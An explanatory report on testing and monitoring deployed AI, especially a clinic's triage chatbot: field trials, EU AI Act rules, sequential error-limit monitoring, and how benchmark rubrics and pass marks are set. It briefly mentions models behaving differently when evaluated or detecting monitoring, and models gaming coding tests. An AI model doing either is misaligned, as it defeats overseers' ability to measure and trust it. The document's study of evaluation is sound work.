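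The TV application's high field score came largely from its testers. Their median ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each became a risk score of 5.00, which matches the midpoint of the seven-point form, so the typical tester was lukewarm. They reported almost no spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0. The choice of the median mattered here too, because averaging the testers' five ratings would have given a field score of 3.46 and a total of 3.55, determined by red teaming.

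Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's gap. Field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed in model testing, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators also scored the field conversations much lower. The other two are plausible given the script of eight prompts. One is a question about why there is no cheese in the ingredients, which makes little sense unless the application has just suggested a recipe. NIST could test these explanations by replaying the field testers' messages as a script and having the same annotators score the answers.

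Chance may also explain part of the gap. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples, and the trees don't yet include margins of error. The data for the trees came from 196 sessions, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The pilot shows that NIST can collect and combine these kinds of evidence, but it can't establish how risky any of the three applications is. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for other evaluators who want to use the approach.

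### Objections to field testing

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people often see testing with real users as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. Researchers have to recruit participants, protect them and pay for the infrastructure. Schwartz and colleagues propose shared testing hubs, so that each organisation wouldn't need its own. A clinic could also keep costs down by running the chatbot silently on messages it already receives, and paying for a trial only if the results were good. Jabbour and colleagues add that human evaluations are subjective and reflect the particular people who took part, and they recommend combining these evaluations with automated tests.

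Few clinics could organise a trial with 79 practices on each side, as the calculation above requires. But if none of 19 testers is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 15%. Small studies are more useful for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. If one patient misreads "urgent", the clinic has a reason to change the wording. Researchers can also measure a more common outcome, such as whether patients understood the advice, which takes fewer people and less time, but patients can understand the advice and still come to harm.

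A trial may also outlast the version it tests. The vendor could freeze the chatbot until the trial ends, which gives a clear result for a version that may no longer be on sale. Or researchers could test the product with its updates, record which version each patient used and check whether the results changed after each update. That is closer to what a clinic buys, but it leaves fewer patients per version, and an update halfway through could make the average result misleading. Either way, the next version will need some further check.

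The ethical objection is that patients in a trial may receive worse advice than a nurse would have given them. Silent running reduces this risk by catching the worst failures before any patient sees them. A nurse can also review the chatbot's advice during the trial, and researchers can agree in advance when they would stop. Supporters of trials can also reply that launching the chatbot without one exposes patients to the same advice, with no comparison group to reveal the harm. This reply is strong if the clinic would launch the chatbot anyway, but much weaker if the clinic could keep its nurse.

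### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions under which providers may test high-risk AI systems in the real world before putting them on the market. It covers testing outside regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. It originally applied only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and emergency triage. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026. Article 60 now also covers AI in products that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I. A new provision, *Article 60a*, lets member states set up similar schemes for the products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

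The provider must write a testing plan and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Elsewhere the provider must wait for authorisation. The provider must also register the test, which may run for up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.

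Participants must give informed consent before the test begins. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions and recommendations. The provider must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test. Authorities can make unannounced inspections, and the provider is liable under EU and national law for any damage. Ethics committees keep any role that EU or national law already gives them.

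These conditions protect participants, but they do not guarantee a good study. The plan must describe the methodology, but Article 60 does not require a comparison group or a minimum number of participants. Some of the conditions also make a rigorous trial harder. Researchers who randomise whole practices would still need consent from each patient taking part, and patients who agree may be more comfortable with chatbots than those who refuse. The researchers would also have at most a year to collect their data.

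For a triage chatbot, reversibility may be the hardest condition to meet. A nurse can overrule advice to wait 48 hours if she sees it soon enough, but she can't undo the delay once the patient has spent those two days at home.

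## The case for continuous checking after deployment

Supporters of continuous checking argue that drift makes every pre-launch test out of date. Suppose the clinic's chatbot passes a benchmark in June and a field trial in September. By January the vendor has updated the model, flu has changed the mix of complaints, and regular users have learned that using the word "chest" gets them a faster appointment. Neither test covered these changes. Vadlamani and colleagues add that competition pushes developers to release quickly, so they have less time to test before launch.

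*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) gives three reasons to monitor a live system. Monitoring can confirm that the system works as expected in real conditions, catch unforeseen outputs, and reveal unexpected consequences of using the system in a new setting. Checking real conversations also partly avoids the problem of models behaving differently under evaluation, although a model might detect the monitoring too.

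### What NIST found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, which for the clinic's chatbot might cover these questions:

| Category | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|
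| Functionality | Does the chatbot still choose the right urgency level? |
| Operational | Does it answer promptly on a busy Monday morning? |
| Human factors | Do patients understand the advice? |
| Security | Can someone trick it into revealing another patient's messages? |
| Compliance | Does it still meet privacy and medical-device rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do patients across the region get care sooner? |

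The report collects practitioners' problems and does not test any monitoring method. Participants lacked trusted standards, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. They found drift hard to detect and often had no correct answers to compare outputs with. Logs were scattered across parts of a system, and qualified staff were hard to hire. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

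Participants also disagreed about some basic questions or could not answer them, including who should monitor, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Under ForHumanity's definition of an audit, a vendor that monitors its own chatbot is not auditing it, but an independent auditor could check the vendor's records against rules fixed in advance.

### Watching an error limit

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as statistical monitoring of a constraint, a property the system must keep. The auditor specifies the constraint, samples live cases, estimates the risk that the system is violating it, and intervenes if that risk is too high.

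The limit that a system is checked against has to be exact. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often COMPAS wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they applied different criteria of fairness.

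The clinic might set a limit that allows the chatbot to give the wrong urgency level in at most 5% of conversations. Each week, a doctor assigns urgency levels to 100 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the chatbot's answers. If the doctor disagrees with the chatbot on seven of them, the estimated error rate is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5% would make seven or more errors in 23% of weeks, so this result is weak evidence that the error rate is above the limit.

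If the evidence becomes strong enough, the clinic has to act quickly. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is rarely time to retrain a live model from scratch. The clinic could instead ask the vendor to restore the previous version, send some types of complaint straight to a nurse, or switch the chatbot off.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the clinic runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the chatbot is exactly at its limit. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 93% (1 − 0.95^52). The clinic would get an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

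A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. But the clinic would then need at least 14 errors among 100 conversations to raise an alarm. If the true error rate rose to 8%, that would happen only about once every 35 weeks.

Sequential methods avoid much of this delay because they carry evidence over from one week to the next. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called testing by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, on each case, bets that the system's error rate is above its limit. After each case it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(loss − limit), where λ is the size of the bet and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With a limit of 0.05 and λ = 1, every error multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and every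 correct answer by 0.95.

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95, which equals 1. The bet is fair, so the monitor's wealth does not grow on average. The chance that a series of fair or losing bets ever turns 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely over the whole run, however often the clinic checks. If the clinic restarts the count each January, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% a year.

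Ten errors among the first 100 conversations would raise the wealth to about 7.9, and a second week like that would take it past 20. If the true error rate were 8% from the start, the alarm would come after just over 500 reviewed conversations on average, or five to six weeks, compared with 35 weeks for the corrected weekly test.

The method can be slow to detect a decline if the chatbot has performed well for a long time. Ten weeks with five errors each would shrink the wealth to about 0.0000002. A jump to a 10% error rate would then take about nine weeks to detect, instead of less than two from a fresh start. Timans and colleagues let λ depend on earlier results, so a monitor can bet less, and lose less, while the results show no sign of trouble. The clinic could also restart the count more often, but it would have to divide its 5% among the restarts.

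Even a fast alarm comes after some patients have received bad advice. If the clinic handles 1,000 conversations a week and reviews 100, about 1,600 patients will have used the chatbot by the time 160 reviews trigger an alarm. At a 10% error rate, about 160 of them will have received the wrong urgency level. Continuous checking can limit the damage from a bad update, but it is a poor substitute for testing the update first.

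### When the right answer is late or missing

These calculations assume that someone knows the right answer for each sampled case. In live use, that answer often arrives late or never. A patient whom the chatbot told to stay at home may recover, go to another clinic or stop replying, and the clinic may not learn which.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its confirmed result the "blind period". It can last days or weeks in card fraud, where the bank waits for customers to report charges they didn't make, and months or years in some clinical settings. Three kinds of drift can occur during this period. The inputs may change, as when flu brings more messages about coughs. The share of each outcome may change, as when more of the patients who write in have true emergencies. Or the right answer for a given input may change,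 as when a dangerous new infection makes an ordinary-looking cough urgent.

The system can also change the outcome that the auditor wants to check its advice against. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a 2026 literature review, describes this as a particular problem in medicine. Suppose the chatbot sends a patient with an early blood infection to hospital, where prompt antibiotics cure her and she goes home the next day. Her record may look like that of someone who never needed to go, and an auditor who relied on it would count good advice as overcautious.

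### Partial remedies

Human review of sampled conversations gives an answer within days and avoids this last problem, because the doctor judges the advice on what the patient had written at the time. The doctor may still be wrong about a patient nobody has examined. Review is also expensive, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests reviewing the cases the model is least certain about, since it often does worst on them. That should find failures sooner, but it would exaggerate the overall error rate. The clinic would need a random sample to check its 5% limit and could review the uncertain cases separately.

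An LLM grader can make a small number of human reviews more useful. Suppose it checks 1,500 conversations and marks 4% as wrong. On another 100 conversations, it finds five errors and a doctor finds seven. The grader seems to underestimate the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with a sequential test. The test's false-alarm guarantee holds even if the grader is poor, though a poor grader saves less time.

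The combined method was tested on a small model that answered exam-style questions, with one true answer and 15 machine-made answers at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true answers alone. That was about 30 steps sooner, but still more than 200 steps after the error passed the tolerated level. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no true answers raised no alarm during the experiment.

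Delayed results are still worth collecting. The clinic could match each conversation with hospital records three months later and use them to check both the doctor's reviews and the grader. However, the results would describe the chatbot as it was three months earlier, and patients may no longer be using that version.

Proxy signals are available immediately. The clinic could track the mix of complaints, the share of patients sent to hospital, how often two models disagree, and how many patients phone the nurse after using the chatbot. Solozobov tested several such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected every case in which the inputs had changed, but none in which only the relation between input and right answer had changed, because those transactions looked the same as before. In the clinic,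 proxies might detect the flu season but miss the new infection. They can also flag harmless changes, since more coughs don't necessarily mean more errors.

Sometimes another document can supply the missing answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which an LLM extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging AI's output. Staff inspect the disagreements and feed confirmed answers back into the monitoring. But the LLM can extract the wrong diagnosis, so someone has to check the extracted diagnoses too.

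Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to sample for, such as a patient mistaking the chatbot's reply for a message from her doctor, but they are poor evidence of how common a failure is. Participants in Rao and colleagues' study complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that automated feedback forms attract mainly unhappy users. People may also not know that they have had a problem, or where to report it. Fewer reports could mean that the chatbot has improved or that patients have given up reporting problems.

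Random human review is the best of these remedies for enforcing an error limit, because it estimates the error rate across all conversations without waiting for outcomes. The others mostly help to decide where to look and when to distrust the reviewers.

### Certifying outcomes

A chatbot could stay within its 5% limit for years without improving anyone's health. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues therefore argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that assurance should certify outcomes rather than outputs. They want independent bodies to verify how a deployed system affects people, including whether its benefits justify its risks. None of the ten existing instruments they compared, including the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework, required evidence of benefit.

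Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification partly on economic grounds. If buyers can't tell a trustworthy system from one that is merely well advertised, they discount every vendor's claims, and a vendor that spends more on safety can't charge more for it. Publishing weaknesses voluntarily may hurt a careful company, because rivals and claimants can use them against it. A certificate would give buyers a result they could compare. The proposed scheme has several tiers, and the higher ones require stronger evidence of outcomes, much as medicine ranks randomised trials above expert opinion.

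*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also aims to assess both process and outcomes, but it uses "outcomes" to mean data, models and experimental results. The clinic's chatbot could be certified on that basis without anyone checking what happened to patients.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes is feasible because leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an outsider could standardise and verify. This argument is good for the lowest tier but much weaker for the higher ones, because most of those records describe the system's outputs or the company's procedures.

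Certifying outcomes for the clinic's chatbot would require several parties to share data. The vendor has the version history and perhaps the conversations, the clinic has the appointments and the nurse's decisions, and the hospital has the diagnoses and admissions. Someone would also have to contact the patients who sought no care. The certifier would need to link these records by patient, and would need a comparison group to show that the chatbot caused any difference in outcomes. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and contracts can restrict this sharing, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent.

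Certification would also change little if buyers ignored it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept this and want certificates to count in purchasing rules and in the decisions of insurers and regulators. A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against safety and governance objectives set by the state.

### The provider's duty under Article 72

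Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements and whether it needs correction. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

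The original Act required the European Commission to produce a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments to the Act, changed that provision. According to a summary from the Council of the European Union, the proposal aimed to give providers more flexibility by dropping the prescribed common plan. A vendor can therefore fit its plan to its product, but an auditor may find it harder to compare vendors' plans.

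The amendments also postponed the duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards meant to help providers comply are still unfinished.

Article 72 sets no error limit, sample size or false-alarm rate, so providers can largely decide how sensitive their monitoring is. It also does not require a hospital that only treats patients who have used the chatbot to give the vendor those patients' records.

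## How best-practice criteria are chosen and whether they measure quality

The meaning of the clinic's 5% error limit depends on what counts as an error, so an auditor has to justify the criteria before anyone can interpret the score.

### Where criteria come from

Laws and regulations bind every vendor, and courts can enforce them, but a legal document may have a different purpose from the auditor's. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) gives the example of drug labels, which regulators approve and some benchmark developers use as an answer key. A label limits how the manufacturer may market the drug. It does not discuss off-label use (prescribing for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved), which makes up 30–80% of medication use in some fields.

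Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question based on a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, resolved a woman's recurrent pancreatitis. They ran the question through an existing benchmark's two automated checks, in which an LLM compares the proposed answer with the drug's label. Both checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they also gave the same LLM the case report, it chose the right answer.

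Technical standards turn broad duties into steps that different auditors can check in the same way. But many cover how a company manages AI, so a vendor could comply with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, without anyone checking the advice its chatbot gives. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* proposes a table of best practices. It relies on the common assumption that better procedures lead to better results, but does not test that assumption.

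Professional guidelines usually cite the evidence for each recommendation, so an auditor can trace a criterion to the supporting studies. But committees write guidelines for typical patients and may take years to update them. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of one of her drugs, and the diuretic she took for it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the drug that caused the swelling and reduced the diuretic. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors that cites guidelines, recommended more of the diuretic and two additional kinds of drug. A rubric based only on heart-failure guidelines might have scored the tool's plan above the physician's.

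Expert panels can judge qualities that no guideline covers, such as whether a reply is kind. They are less reliable at judging which treatment works, because a doctor never sees how the same patient would have done on another. Panels may add less to guidelines than they appear to. Kaul and Khurshid analysed HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of questions from clinicians, and found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a guideline or similar document. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Some of the departures are probably poor practice, but some may reflect good judgement that experts leave out when they write criteria.

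A human baseline shows how people perform on the same task as the AI system. The result depends on which people take part and what they are allowed to do. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant more highly. This is good evidence about written answers, but it does not compare the model with a doctor who can examine the patient.

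Current practice is the most relevant comparison for a clinic deciding whether to replace its phone line, but it is a poor standard of correctness, because a chatbot that matches the nurses perfectly also copies their mistakes. For example, when the Finnish symptom checker and the nurse chose different triage levels, the mismatch alone could not show which was right.

### How physicians write a rubric

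HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by AI models. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

In HealthBench, a physician reads the conversation and lists what a good reply should include or avoid. Each item becomes a criterion with positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, such as one on emergency referral. An LLM, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

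*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. About 85% of the criteria each applied to a single conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

The weights are the hardest part to defend. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points without a transparent reason for valuing one element above another. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from guidelines and the strength of the evidence behind them. These criteria are easier to explain, but they have the same gaps as the guidelines, including the one that affected the woman with swollen feet.

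Rubric writers also need a way to settle disagreements. In HealthBench's check of its grader, physicians had chosen the relevant shared criteria by consensus, but usually only two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. Kaul and Khurshid found that in the 5,105 cases about factual accuracy, GPT-4.1's accuracy could have been anywhere from 66% to 100%, even if the label was right whenever GPT-4.1 and both physicians agreed. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that a criterion has been applied correctly.

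This step takes more work in newer benchmarks. For *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two ruled on disputes. All the physicians who wrote, reviewed or ruled on criteria declared any conflicts of interest, and none made the final decision on a criterion where they had a direct conflict.

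Such careful work takes a lot of time. Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. A physician spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and a colleague spent another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. At that rate, a clinic that wanted 100 cases of its own would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of physicians' time.

The choice of cases also affects what a score means. Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three leading models had scored above 50%, and OpenAI chose HealthBench Professional's examples partly because they were difficult for its best models. A low score on either benchmark partly reflects that selection, so it does not estimate how often a model fails with ordinary patients.

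### From a guideline sentence to a score

Suppose the clinic wants to score replies to the patient who is still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, using this sentence from a guideline: "Refer patients with acute asthma to hospital immediately if symptoms persist after repeated doses of a reliever inhaler."

The evaluator first checks that the sentence applies to the patient. It does, because he has asthma and is no better after repeated doses. If he had left out the number of doses, the right criterion might be that the chatbot asks how many he has taken.

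Next, the evaluator rewrites the sentence as something a grader can find in the reply. For example, a grader can answer yes or no to "Tells the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now", whereas "Handles the asthma attack appropriately" leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives similar rules to an LLM that writes rubrics. Each criterion must describe a result rather than a step, use the patient's actual details and be answerable on its own. For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent.

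The wording of a criterion should also match the strength of the evidence, a rule from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. If the guideline had asked doctors only to "consider" referral, a criterion that required it would be too strict. Another rule in the paper is to score each medical claim only once. If the evaluator gave points for sending the patient to hospital now and deducted points for telling him to wait, one piece of bad advice would count twice.

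The last step is to set the points. Here are two possible sets:

| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now | +10 | +5 |
| Explains how to use the inhaler in the meantime | +3 | +3 |
| Uses words a patient would understand | +2 | +2 |
| Advises him to drive himself to hospital | −5 | −5 |

One chatbot tells the patient to go to hospital immediately, but it uses medical jargon and doesn't mention the inhaler. Another explains the inhaler clearly but tells him to book an appointment within two days. Under Version A, the first reply scores 10 of 15 points (67%) and the second scores 5 of 15 (33%). Under Version B, both score 5 of 10 (50%), although following the second reply's advice could kill him.

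Giving major criteria larger weights helps, but enough minor criteria can always outweigh them. Making the first criterion mandatory is safer and is in line with the Singapore AI Safety Institute's advice on unacceptable failures.

### Checklists for benchmarks

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for AI benchmarks, drawn from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The practices cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They include defining the ability being tested, involving experts, reporting human performance, publishing the code and naming a contact person.

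At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for a practice the benchmark fully met, 10 for one it partly met, 5 for one it only mentioned and 0 for one it didn't address. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design and 6.1 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and 14 did not report uncertainty or repeat their runs. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

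These scores are now out of date, and they measured how well a benchmark followed 46 practices rather than whether it was right. A triage benchmark could get full marks even if its answer key were wrong. All the practices have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability being tested. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess construct validity, because that would take experts in each field.

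*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, has a similar weakness. It gives two points for expert involvement if the developers clearly describe the experts' qualifications and tasks, one if the description is vague and none if they don't mention experts. This rewards good reporting, which helps an auditor, but the experts may still have written poor criteria.

### Do related benchmarks measure the same ability?

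In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A single benchmark may contain wrong answers or questions the model saw in training, but several benchmarks of the same ability should together give a better estimate of it.

Psychologists make such estimates with latent factor models, which treat each test score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus error. Kearns found that when researchers apply these models to LLMs, the main "ability" is often just the LLM's size, because larger LLMs do better on almost everything. Methods that predict scores from size, on the other hand, ignore measurement error. In Kearns's model, size influences abilities, abilities influence scores, and scores can contain error. This model fitted the results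 from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model.

Comparing tests can reveal that two with the same label measure different things. But combining tests only cancels errors that differ between them. If the answer keys for five medical benchmarks all come from the same outdated guideline, the benchmarks' results will agree and will all reflect the guideline's mistakes.

Few evaluators make the comparison with patients' outcomes that would expose a shared mistake. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of LLMs that nominally concerned treatment. In 702 of them (89%), the standard for a good answer was something other than what happened to real patients.

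### The same care plans judged in four ways

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The study followed 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025.

Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often work where there is no doctor. The health worker wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then assessed the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the LLM could not affect anyone's care. Research staff also offered eligible patients extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

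The health workers took much of the advice. They changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. For 95% of patients, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

Abaluck and colleagues then judged the plans in four ways. The physicians who had seen the patients rated both versions without being told which was which. The researchers compared each plan with the physician's own and checked the tests and treatments against laboratory results. Finally, academic physicians read the notes for 59 patients and rated both versions, also blind.

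| Judged by | Measure | Original plan | Change after LLM advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plans with any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with any error | 93.2% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plans with any error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Comparison with the physician's plan | Plans missing a drug the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 points (borderline) |
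| Laboratory results | Patients given an unnecessary malaria test | 52.2% | −3.8 points |
| Laboratory results | Patients given an unnecessary urinary infection test | 7.1% | +3.7 points |
| Laboratory results | Patients given an unnecessary anaemia test | 8.2% | +5.1 points |
| Laboratory results | Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 points (not significant) |

"Unnecessary" here means that the patient had no relevant symptoms or tested negative. Doctors have to order some tests that come back negative, but the LLM's advice led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urinary tests, with only one positive result in each group.

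The on-site physicians did see small improvements. Missing medications fell by 2.5 percentage points and missing care instructions by 2.2, both from about 40%. But tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

The academic reviewers judged the same 59 cases much more favourably than the on-site physicians did, so the choice of patients can't explain the gap. The researchers had picked those patients because the on-site physician saw a serious problem in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions. The 15.8-point improvement is therefore useful for comparing judges but doesn't estimate the effect on a typical patient.

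Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted the health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers may have known more about the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about a different problem or was unlikely to take the tablets. Following the patients for a year would help show who was right, but the study ended with the visit.

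The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard. Laboratory tests found signs of anaemia in 10.9% of patients and of urinary infection in 4.2%, but the physicians had failed to order the test in most of those cases, so a chatbot that copied them exactly would have missed the same patients.

The effect was small partly because of the advice itself. The LLM made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer, so they picked good suggestions only slightly better than chance. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions on laboratory tests improved, but most of the gap remained.

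The LLM dates from early 2025 or before, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but what they show about judges is less likely to go out of date. Reviewers who see only the notes can't know what the health worker failed to ask or record, and they may reward a plan because it looks thorough on paper. A grader who reads a transcript from the clinic's chatbot has the same limitation. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of LLM support in live clinics, and both had relied on reviews of records.

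### Passing tests and acceptable code

A coding benchmark can score an AI's change to a program by running automated tests, which is fast and applies the same checks to every model. But the tests cover only the behaviour that their writers thought of. Even when a change passes, the maintainer who decides whether the project accepts it may reject it because the code is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. A test can also reject a correct solution, for example if it requires an error message with wording that the task never specified.

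An evaluator could measure how well test results predict acceptable code by asking maintainers to review a random sample of changes without seeing the results. Suppose they accept 60% of the changes that passed and 10% of those that failed. A model that passes the tests 70% of the time would then produce acceptable code 45% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). The evaluator would have to repeat the review for other models, since one that had learned to pass tests by writing less readable code could have the same pass rate but far fewer acceptable changes.

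### How to set a pass mark

Even with a good set of criteria, auditors must decide how many of them a system has to meet. Medical schools often set a pass mark by having examiners give each candidate an overall judgement as well as a score. The pass mark is the typical score of the candidates the examiners consider borderline.

Zheng and colleagues based their threshold on replies that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians scored these replies, which met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, so Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10. A reply that meets nine criteria or fewer gets no credit, and one that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, gets (*s* − 9) ÷ 21. A reply that meets 20 criteria therefore scores 52% instead of the 67% that a simple average would give. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models tested, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this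 rule.

The threshold is less meaningful than its origin suggests. The physicians' median was nine, so at least half of their replies would have received no credit. Nobody first judged which replies were acceptable, although examiners do this with borderline candidates. In addition, physicians scored the human replies, while GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, scored the models' replies.

Two groups of physicians graded the models' replies to 250 cases and found that the replies met 51% and 54% of the criteria, compared with 34% for the physicians' replies in the earlier exercise. The models may have given better answers, or the rubrics may reward completeness, so that doctors who answer briefly lose points for omitting details the patient didn't need. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Zheng and colleagues warn against using the threshold to decide whether a system is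 safe for patients.

For the clinic, it would make more sense to ask doctors which complete replies they would send to a patient, and then find the score that best separates those replies from the rest. A reply would have to meet the mandatory criteria as well as reach that score.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

The EU AI Act leaves most of these choices to the provider. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and then to test the system against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article sets numerical values for these thresholds or levels. Both apply from the same postponed dates as Article 72; for emergency triage, that date is 2 December 2027.

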